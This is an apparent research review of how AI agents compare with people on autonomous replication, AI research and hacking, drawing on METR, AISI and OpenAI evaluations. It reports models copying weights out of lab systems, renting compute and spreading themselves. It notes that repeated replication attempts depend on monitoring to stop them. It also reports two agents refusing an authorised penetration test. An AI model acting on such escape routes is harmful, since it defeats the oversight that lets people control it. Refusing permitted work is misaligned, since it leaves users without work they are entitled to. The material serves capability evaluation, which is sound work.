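OpenAI had a similar result with GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model passed none of 100 trials on replication tasks, though it completed some substeps. In one task, it had to use an account on Microsoft's cloud service to load an open-source language model and make it available to other programs. Simplified versions of the tasks offered hints or covered only part of a job. In the same tests, GPT-4o solved 95% of OpenAI's coding interview problems at least once when given 100 attempts at each.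 OpenAI concluded that the model could not robustly take autonomous actions.

### Half an hour of human time

METR's results for GPT-4o look quite different because it used easier tasks and compared the model with people. Its 2024 suite had 77 tasks from 30 families, covering software, machine learning, hacking, research and reasoning. People needed two minutes to count the days since a date, about half an hour to write a program to convert data from one format to another, and nearly 16 hours to train a model to classify monkeys by their calls.

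METR ran each agent ten times per task and scored each run from 0 to 1. It sorted the tasks into six groups by how long they take people, from 1 to 4 minutes in the shortest group to 16 to 64 hours in the longest, and gave each group equal weight. Three of the groups cover tasks of up to an hour, so someone who completed all of those tasks and none of the longer ones would score 50%.

GPT-4o performed about as well as people given 30 minutes per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, did slightly better. The agents often cost about a tenth as much as a person on the tasks they completed.

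The 30-minute figure is uncertain. METR estimated what people would have achieved in half an hour from the times they took to finish, rather than stopping them at that point. It had at most two people per task, and their times varied widely. Most had three or more years of technical experience, but not necessarily in the relevant field, so a specialist might have done much more in 30 minutes. METR also points out that it made the tasks easier than real replication or cybercrime, so an agent could match people on all of them without being dangerous.

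Later that year, METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. METR found that neither outperformed the best public model it had tested, but said it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. When METR tested DeepSeek-V3, it reported that by February 2025 the full version of o1 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both overtaken the original Sonnet on its general autonomy tasks.

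By 2024, agents were far below people only on longer work. They could match people given half an hour and still score zero on replication, because replication takes a long series of steps and one bad step can ruin it.

### What went wrong in the runs

METR asked trained annotators to identify the most important mistake in each of 152 failed GPT-4o runs. Five kinds of mistake accounted for about three-quarters of the failures.

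| Main mistake | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning about what to do next | 43 |
| A plan with a serious flaw | 25 |
| Submitting an answer too early | 18 |
| Code that was invalid or did the wrong thing | 15 |
| Misreading a result, such as taking a failure for a success | 12 |

METR then judged how hard each failure would be to fix. It attributed 68 failures (45%) to real limits of the model. It classed another 78 (51%) as spurious, meaning that a better scaffold or some further training, neither specific to the task, would probably fix them. The remaining six needed changes that might make the agent worse at other tasks.

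Most of these mistakes began in the model's own output, and the scaffold did not catch them, so calling a failure "spurious" does not mean that the scaffold caused it.

*AI Finds A Way* lists GPT-4's tendency to hallucinate, or state things that are false or baseless, among the reasons ARC found it unfit for replication. GPT-4o had a related fault, which was to jump to conclusions that nothing earlier in the run supported. Although this fault was in the model, a scaffold could have detected it. When METR showed 20 such steps to GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, it recognised all 20 as unsupported. This doesn't show how often it would also have rejected sound steps.

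METR tested the remedy by hand on ten failed runs. It rewound each run to the unsupported step, had the model generate new actions until one made sense, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. If the same rate held for all 78 spurious failures, about a fifth of the 152 failed runs would have passed. This estimate is very rough because METR had picked the fault it thought would be easiest to fix, but it suggests that the elicitation gap was real and far too small to explain all the failures.

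In half of the runs that still failed after this repair, the agent repeated the same or nearly the same command until it ran out of tokens. This tendency also came from the model, but a different scaffold could reduce its effect, as switching to Triframe did for DeepSeek-V3.

Giving up early was also mostly the model's fault. In one task, the agent had to find the word that produces a given hash, a code that is easy to compute from a word but can't be directly reversed. GPT-4o wrote a program to try combinations of letters, ran it once, and then submitted the guess "fence" with plenty of budget left. Companies had trained these models mainly to answer people in conversation, where a quick reply is normal, which may have made them stop too soon.

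When an agent lost track of its goal, the cause could be the scaffold, the model or both. Early models had small context windows, and the TaskRabbit agent was already running out of space when it began talking to the worker. METR's 2024 scaffold made room by deleting the middle of the record, but always kept the instructions, the first few actions and the latest ones. The agent could therefore lose what it had learned halfway through, but not the goal.

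GPT-4o could still drift off task. One task was to correct a typing error in the settings of a physics simulation, which took people about four minutes. The agent found that the file it needed didn't exist, wrote several paragraphs of jargon about mathematically normalised vectors, and failed. The scaffold hadn't removed the instructions, so this failure came from the model. METR saw such nonsense mainly in longer runs.

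These faults help explain why METR found agents worse than people at turning a larger budget into better results. An agent that loops or quits gains little from another hour. This weakness has since shrunk. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones do.

A few failures came entirely or almost entirely from the set-up. GPT-4o sometimes filled a tool call with so many blank characters that the call broke and the run ended. A few lines of error handling in the scaffold would have let the agent try again. The CAPTCHA in the TaskRabbit run probably expired partly because a person was operating the browser by hand.

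### Replication after 2024

AISI returned to the question with a larger set of tests. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divided replication into four parts: getting resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's systems, installing them on another computer, and staying in operation there. It covered these parts with 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five frontier models.

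The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They had trouble passing identity checks at banks and cloud companies and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replication but were improving fast.

The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 score above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. Pass@10 counts a single success in ten attempts, so an agent with only a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would score above 50%. The model could therefore sometimes do these tasks, but the score doesn't show that it could do them reliably.

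Kinniment and colleagues were right to warn that their result might not hold for the next models. In the AI Security Institute's first public review of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on replication subtasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. Transformer covered this rise in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

The institute cautions that agents did these subtasks in simplified, controlled settings, and that success there doesn't mean they could replicate under real conditions. To replicate, an agent would have to complete all four parts. If it has an independent 60% chance of completing each one, it will complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). In a real attempt, it would also have to get past security staff trying to stop it, which the subtasks mostly leave out.

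However, a model trying to replicate needs to succeed only once, and ten independent attempts at 13% each would give it a 75% chance. The low chance of completing the whole series on any one attempt is therefore reassuring only if someone would notice the failures and stop further attempts. In 2023, a developer could argue that its model failed at almost every step. With success rates on the steps above 60%, a developer's argument depends much more on security and monitoring.

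## How do agents compare with people at software and AI research?

In the first replication tests, evaluators had no human result to compare with the agent's. Comparison is easier in research engineering because evaluators can hire people who do it for a living, and much of the work has a measurable result, such as how fast a program runs. Since 2024, evaluators have used such comparisons to judge how close agents are to doing AI research themselves.

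### Seven problems and 61 experts

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, 2024) was the first careful comparison of agents with people at AI research. It has seven task environments, each a small machine-learning problem that an expert could make progress on in a day.

| Environment | The job | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model, without changing its result | Running time |
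| Optimize a kernel | Write a fast program for one calculation on a graphics processor | Running time |
| Fix embedding | Repair a model after someone scrambled the table that turns words into numbers | How well the model predicts text |
| Scaling law experiment | Predict the best design for a large training run from much smaller ones | How good the prediction is |
| Restricted architecture | Build a model that fills in missing words, without using division or exponentials | How well the model predicts text |
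| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Turn a small, old model into a chatbot that answers questions | How often its answers win a comparison |
| Rust scaffolding | Write prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve programming contest problems | Share of problems solved |

Wijk and colleagues put every result on a common scale so that they could average seconds, prediction errors and win rates. The shared starting solution scores 0, a strong reference solution scores 1, and anything better than the reference scores more than 1. In the two speed tasks, the scale follows the logarithm of the running time. If the starting program takes 80 seconds and the reference takes 20, a program that takes 40 seconds scores 0.5, because it halves the time once and the reference halves it twice.

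The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. The problems were therefore hard but solvable, so a low score for an agent is informative.

The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

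The agents' early lead came mostly from speed. They could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person. One agent also wrote a program for the graphics processor that ran faster than any expert's. People needed much of their first two hours to read the code and decide what to try. They also knew they had eight hours, so they had little reason to aim for a good score after two.

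Extra time helped the agents much less than it helped people. The agents tended to get stuck, so the best way to use more time was to split it into short, separate runs and keep the best result. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of scoring 0.6 in a half-hour run and otherwise scores close to zero. In two hours it gets four runs and has a 34% chance of at least one 0.6. In eight hours it gets 16 runs, which raises the chance to 81%, and in 32 hours it gets 64, which makes it nearly certain. More time than that adds almost nothing, because each run starts from scratch, while a person keeps building on their earlier work.

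The 32-hour human results were also the best of separate eight-hour attempts. One expert who spent all 32 hours on the same problem would probably have done better.

These models are now obsolete, and METR has since used the RE-Bench problems in its time-horizon suite. In METR's 2026 tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, much newer agents showed the same pattern, giving better value than people on small budgets but worse value on large ones.

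### Reproducing published papers

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) gave agents a longer job, which was to reproduce the main results of a machine-learning paper without the original code. OpenAI chose 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and worked with their authors to divide each reproduction into small, checkable parts, 8,316 in total. A language model graded the agents' work on these parts. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%.

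For comparison, OpenAI recruited people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning. They scored 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. It was ahead at first, but its score soon levelled off, and the people overtook it after about a day.

Three papers are too few to measure the gap precisely, and taking the best of three attempts favours the human specialists. "Below human level" here meant that the agent did about two-thirds as much as specialists who completed less than half of the job themselves. The result is also out of date, since agents can now complete far longer tasks than o1 could.

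### From minutes to most of a day

METR's time horizons are the longest record of that change. The table gives the 50% horizons, with the older values taken from METR's January 2026 tables. The values for o1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee, who wrote after METR corrected its fitting procedure in March.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Predates the March 2026 correction? |
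|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes | Yes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Not given | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | Yes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours | Yes |
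| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours | Not given | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | On METR's chart since May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long for the suite to measure reliably | No |

The correction doesn't change the overall picture. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. Lee puts GPT-5's horizon at about 3 hours, compared with more than 3.5 hours in the January table. The series leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, whose measured horizon METR does not consider robust.

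From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling roughly every four and a half months.

The exact pace depends on the tasks and the starting date. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher later ones make a trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. Over a year, horizons that double every 131 days grow about sevenfold, while those that double every 89 days grow about 17-fold.

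Errors in the human times seem to affect the estimated pace of progress less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, included the uncertainty in those times and the human attempts that METR had dropped. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This increase supports METR's suspicion that its times for difficult tasks are too short. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two baseliners would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, in either direction.

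ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If it had, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the trend would be too flat. Witkin had the opposite worry, that specialists would finish the long tasks in a fraction of the recorded time. Both errors would vary with task length, and settling either question would take more data on individual baseliners.

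The early part of the series may also exaggerate how much agents improved. Most of the increase from GPT-4o's 5 minutes to o1's 40 minutes is in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely more difficult for agents. The recent growth is therefore more impressive than it looks as a straight line on METR's chart.

### A working week

By May 2026, METR's suite had too few difficult tasks to measure the best models. METR published results from a new suite, TH2, on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models and concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research, which its full title describes as "getting harder to measure".

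Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a new METR test suite that includes tasks METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. METR still expresses difficulty as the time a task takes a person.

On these tasks, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week. Faisal (2026), crediting the technology publication The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, and agents with a 40-hour horizon would reach 160 hours, about a working month, in a little over seven months.

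The working-week figure of 40 hours is plausible. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. Reaching 40 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra, would take 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months. This check is rough because the two figures come from different test suites and the 12-hour figure is very uncertain.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions another estimate, by Benjamin Todd, founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's index of benchmark scores to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. The agreement between the estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because Todd's conversion relies on a rule of thumb from METR's earlier results, in which about five points on a similar index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon.

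The reliability of the new horizons depends on the human completion times used to calculate them. Even in the previous suite, METR had measured few of the times for tasks of eight hours or more. If the estimates for the longest tasks are double the true times, the horizon is too high by up to one doubling, or 3.6 months of progress. An error of that size could easily mean that the true horizon is half a week, but not that it is an hour.

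The 80% horizon is also much shorter. Naam puts Mythos Preview's at about 4 hours, when its 50% horizon was at least 16.

### Tasks that need judgement

A program could check the answers to the long tasks in METR's earlier suites. Developers can also train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is harder when success is slow to appear or difficult to define, as when a researcher chooses which question to work on next. A model could therefore improve rapidly at tasks a program can check without becoming much better at research judgement.

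METR added two kinds of task to look for this gap. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Accounts of the first result conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful. It also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. METR's own wording is the best guide, and it describes agents that improved a great deal in a year and have just about reached an acceptable standard. It does not show that agents can design evaluations as well as METR's researchers, or that they cannot design them at all.

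The design task closely resembles part of a researcher's job. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring, anticipate how a model might cheat, and judge whether anyone would learn from the result. METR's staff are also well placed to recognise a useful evaluation, but this is their own specialty, and their taste may differ from that of researchers elsewhere.

Scoring philosophical arguments seems further from AI research, but like reviewing a colleague's proposal, it requires telling a good argument from a merely fluent one without an answer key. A weakness at this would matter for any agent that had to choose among its own ideas, though how much depends on whether judgement in one field carries over to another, which nobody has established.

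Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who also studies agents' reliability, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Matt Putz, one of the study's contributors, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check. Judgement has no reliable doubling time, so the 3.6-month figure cannot be extended to it.

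Some critics think horizons also exaggerate what agents can do in ordinary work. Naam calculates that forecasts based on horizons overstate the tasks agents reliably complete inside OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 30.

METR's update also covers only public models, so it could understate what the best agents can do. By October, Anthropic had finished training three models that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Because horizons double every few months, a public chart can be a full doubling behind a developer's unreleased models.

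### How close was Anthropic to its own threshold?

Anthropic's models would meet its threshold for automated research if they could replace its whole research staff or if they doubled its rate of progress. Agent tests can help show that the models cannot yet replace the staff, since an agent that is only borderline at designing an evaluation could not replace everyone who designs them. The tests are much less useful for judging the rate of progress, because nobody knows what score an agent needs before it doubles the pace of a company's research.

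During 2026, Anthropic therefore relied more on direct estimates of its own pace. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same.) In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

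METR checked the August conclusion at Anthropic's invitation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Anthropic's description of "less than a factor of 2" was literally true, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it that the speed-up was within 2% of that threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

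No measurement of research progress is accurate to a few hundredths, so with a threshold of exactly 2, there is a wide range of estimates for which a developer can reasonably say either that it has crossed or that it hasn't. If the threshold is meant as an early warning, it is sensible to act near the bottom of that range. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

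### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR made a broader assessment of Anthropic at the same time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

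METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR plotted each model's score against time and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

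Comparing Anthropic's models only with its earlier ones may overstate how much AI research as a whole has sped up. When METR included models from every developer, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. METR gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic may have been behind and caught up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the combined trend understates what Anthropic has achieved. The published scores are not enough to tell which is right.

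The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at a speed-up of 1.4, but by different reasoning. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring a single jump in ability. Such a jump steepens any straight line fitted to the later points, even if progress before and after it continues at the old rate. Allowing for the jump lowers the speed-up to Ord's figure.

This objection is reasonable if one considers only public models. As thezvi argues, the unreleased models weaken it because they kept improving quickly after the jump. But three more models are not much evidence for telling a steeper slope from a second jump. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic did not redact.

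METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its broad conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR also noted that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

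That reason for secrecy is credible, since a detailed account of what makes research faster would help competitors speed up theirs. The published scores alone make some acceleration likely, but the figure could be well below 2. To be confident that it is close to 2, readers have to trust METR's reading of data that outsiders can't examine.

METR had no financial stake in the answer, and its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, as thezvi points out. That makes its judgement more believable but does not replace the evidence.

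The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training runs did not cause it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

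The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up. This is compatible with METR's finding about training runs, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But the economists' finding makes the 80% figure look uncertain, and METR also says it is uncertain.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow during the period used for comparison. The index could also understate the improvement. Rodriguez mentions METR's observation that models' mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to help settle problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

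### Why research speeds up before agents match researchers

METR learned from Anthropic's staff that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat, summarized METR's view as being that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". Anthropic was thus moving about twice as fast with agents that were still worse at research than its staff.

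These findings are compatible because an agent can save a researcher time without being as good as the researcher. Suppose a job takes a researcher four hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and the researcher needs 15 minutes to check the result. (OpenAI reports a 46% success rate on its own research tasks of two to four hours.) The researcher always spends the 15 minutes and must also do the job in the 54% of cases where the agent fails. The average time is 0.25 + 0.54 × 4, or about 2.4 hours, so the researcher works about 1.7 times as fast even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds.

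The saving depends on quick and accurate checking. If checking took two hours, the average time would be just over four hours and the agent would save no time. If the researcher missed some of the failures, later work would rest on wrong results. Agents therefore help most with work whose results are easy to test, which is also the work that METR's time horizons measure.

Agents also let researchers try ideas that would not justify a person's time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that contestants METR interviewed about the effort behind their NanoGPT improvements had spent most of their hours on ideas that didn't work. Someone who can test a bad idea in minutes can try many more of them. Rodriguez quotes one Anthropic researcher as saying that colleagues "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The agent doesn't need good judgment about ideas as long as a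 person with good judgment chooses among the results.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports heavy use of agents by the company's researchers. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of tokens a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This implies they think agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, since 60% of the team would be doing the work of the whole team (1 ÷ 0.6). These answers are only opinions, but people probably answer more carefully when asked what they would give up than when asked how much faster they feel.

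In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

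Even if the figure of 12 were accurate for the work that agents do, the company could still end up only twice as fast overall. Suppose agents make 55% of a research project 12 times as fast and leave the rest unchanged. A 100-day project would then take about 50 days, with 45 for the unchanged part and between 4 and 5 for the agents' part. The unchanged part might include choosing a direction, interpreting unclear results and waiting for experiments to finish. Even if the agents worked instantly, the project would still take 45 days.

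Agents would speed up research much more if they took over more of the remaining work. If they sped up 90% of the project by the same factor of 12, that part would take 7.5 days and the rest 10. The total of 17.5 days would make research almost six times as fast as without AI. By August, according to Rodriguez, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, after doing almost none earlier in the year. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It found no significant shortage of computing power, data or new methods that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this and had changed its mind several times during the assessment.

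## How do agents compare with security professionals?

Hacking is easier to score than research, because an attacker either gets into a system or doesn't. Choosing which people to compare an agent with is harder. "Human level" could refer to a novice, a professional tester or a government hacking team, and their abilities differ greatly.

### Puzzles, simulated networks and real systems

Most hacking tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, a format from security competitions. The player has to find a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. The competitions also provide a human benchmark called first-solve time, which is the time from the start of the competition until any team solves the puzzle. This is a demanding standard because it is set by the fastest of many teams, but a long first-solve time may include hours that the team spent on other puzzles.

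A puzzle usually tests only one or two skills. Evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines, to test whether an agent can combine many steps. Few experts have days to spare for a full attempt, so evaluators typically compare the agent with an estimate of the hours an expert would need.

The most realistic option is a supervised test on real systems. Companies hire penetration testers to try to break into their networks and report the weaknesses they find. Researchers can have agents and penetration testers search the same network, then compare their findings. Such a test is expensive, and it is hard to repeat because the owner repairs the weaknesses afterwards.

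### What agents could solve in 2024

*Cybench* (2024) collects 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions. The first human team to solve the easiest puzzle took two minutes, and the first to solve the hardest took 24 hours 54 minutes. Without hints, the best models of the time solved only puzzles that the first human team had solved in 11 minutes or less, and they succeeded in most of their attempts at those.

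That October, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American institute repaired faults in some of the *Cybench* puzzles and gave the model ten attempts at each (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It solved 13 of the 40 at least once. The first human team to solve each puzzle had taken 11 minutes or less on nine of those 13, and between 20 and 75 minutes on the other four. None of the four models compared solved any of the 16 puzzles that had taken the first team longer than 75 minutes.

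The apparent limit of 11 minutes therefore depended partly on the set-up. Even GPT-4o, the weakest model in the comparison, solved the 75-minute puzzle once in ten attempts. US AISI and UK AISI's public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, gives the Claude model's solve rate as 32.5% without mentioning that a puzzle counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Claude passed 26.5% of its individual attempts.

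The British institute used 47 puzzles, 32 of them private, and had experts rate the skill each one required. The lowest level, non-expert, meant a technical person with little knowledge of security, such as a software engineer. An apprentice had one to three years of professional security experience, and a practitioner three to ten. With ten attempts per puzzle, Claude solved 90% of the non-expert puzzles and 36% of the apprentice ones. The previous version solved 29% of the apprentice puzzles, but there were only 14 of them, so the difference is one puzzle. All the models failed three puzzles rated at practitioner level or above.

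These levels are experts' opinions about who could solve a puzzle. The institutes did not test apprentices, and they called competition results only a rough proxy for typical human performance. They also spent far less on the agents than hiring a person would have cost, so they may have underestimated what the models could do.

British testers then gave the model hints to see how much help it needed. Their results show that an agent in 2024 could fail at the technical work itself even when told what to do. On one hard task, the model consistently found two of the three weaknesses but couldn't get through the central part with hints. On another, it couldn't write a working program after the testers supplied the right approach and an outline.

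### Ten professionals and a university network

A year later, in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents and professionals on a large university's computer-science network of about 8,000 machines. They recruited ten professionals through referrals and security organisations, paid each $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. Each participant had an account with student permissions. A researcher watched each agent while it ran and could stop it, while the university's IT staff monitored the network.

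The main agent used ARTEMIS, a scaffold that Lin and colleagues built. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor model assigns work to helper agents, up to eight at a time in this study, and a separate module tries to confirm each finding before the agent reports it. One version ran entirely on GPT-5, while the other used a mixture of five models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. Each version ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

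Participants earned between 1 and 8 points for the severity of each valid weakness, plus points for how difficult it was to find and to exploit. If they showed that a weakness existed but didn't exploit it, they lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them. For example, a critical weakness with 8 points for severity might be rated 4 for finding and 5 for exploiting. Someone who exploits it gets 8 + 4 + 5 = 17 points, and someone who only confirms it gets 8 + 4 − 1 = 11.

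The table shows eight of the 15 people and agents in the ranking.

| Rank | Participant | Reports submitted | Valid | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Third-best professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
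| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-ranked professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. Lin and colleagues devised their own scoring system, which rewarded difficulty more than the industry usually does, but the agent's rank doesn't depend much on that choice. It would come second if scored on severity alone, and third if scored only on difficulty or only on the number of valid findings.

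The scaffold mattered at least as much as the model. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS beat half of the professionals, Codex beat two, and CyAgent, the scaffold from *Cybench*, beat none. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes. Claude Code and MAPTA, an agent built for hacking, found nothing because they refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without a refusal, so those zeros were not evidence that the models lacked ability.

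Puzzles would not have revealed this difference. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the *Cybench* puzzles when run in ARTEMIS and 45.9% when run in CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. ARTEMIS adds no knowledge of security, and its planning and memory help only on jobs long enough to need them.

### False reports, cost and missed weaknesses

The agents' reports were much less accurate than the professionals'. Seven of the 22 reports from the two versions of ARTEMIS were false, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page, a mistake that is hard to make when looking at the page on a screen. The scoring formula does not penalize false reports, but a client would have to pay someone to check them.

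Lin and colleagues' abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 agent is the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second, beating nine professionals, cost $59 an hour, only slightly less than the average professional. It was much cheaper than the people in the study, who received up to $200 an hour. The agents' costs exclude the cost of the researcher who watched them.

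Eight of the ten professionals found a critical weakness that let them take control of Windows computers through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, struggled with the page, reported minor faults in the same system and moved on. The best professionals tended to explore a weakness further after finding it, while ARTEMIS usually submitted it at once.

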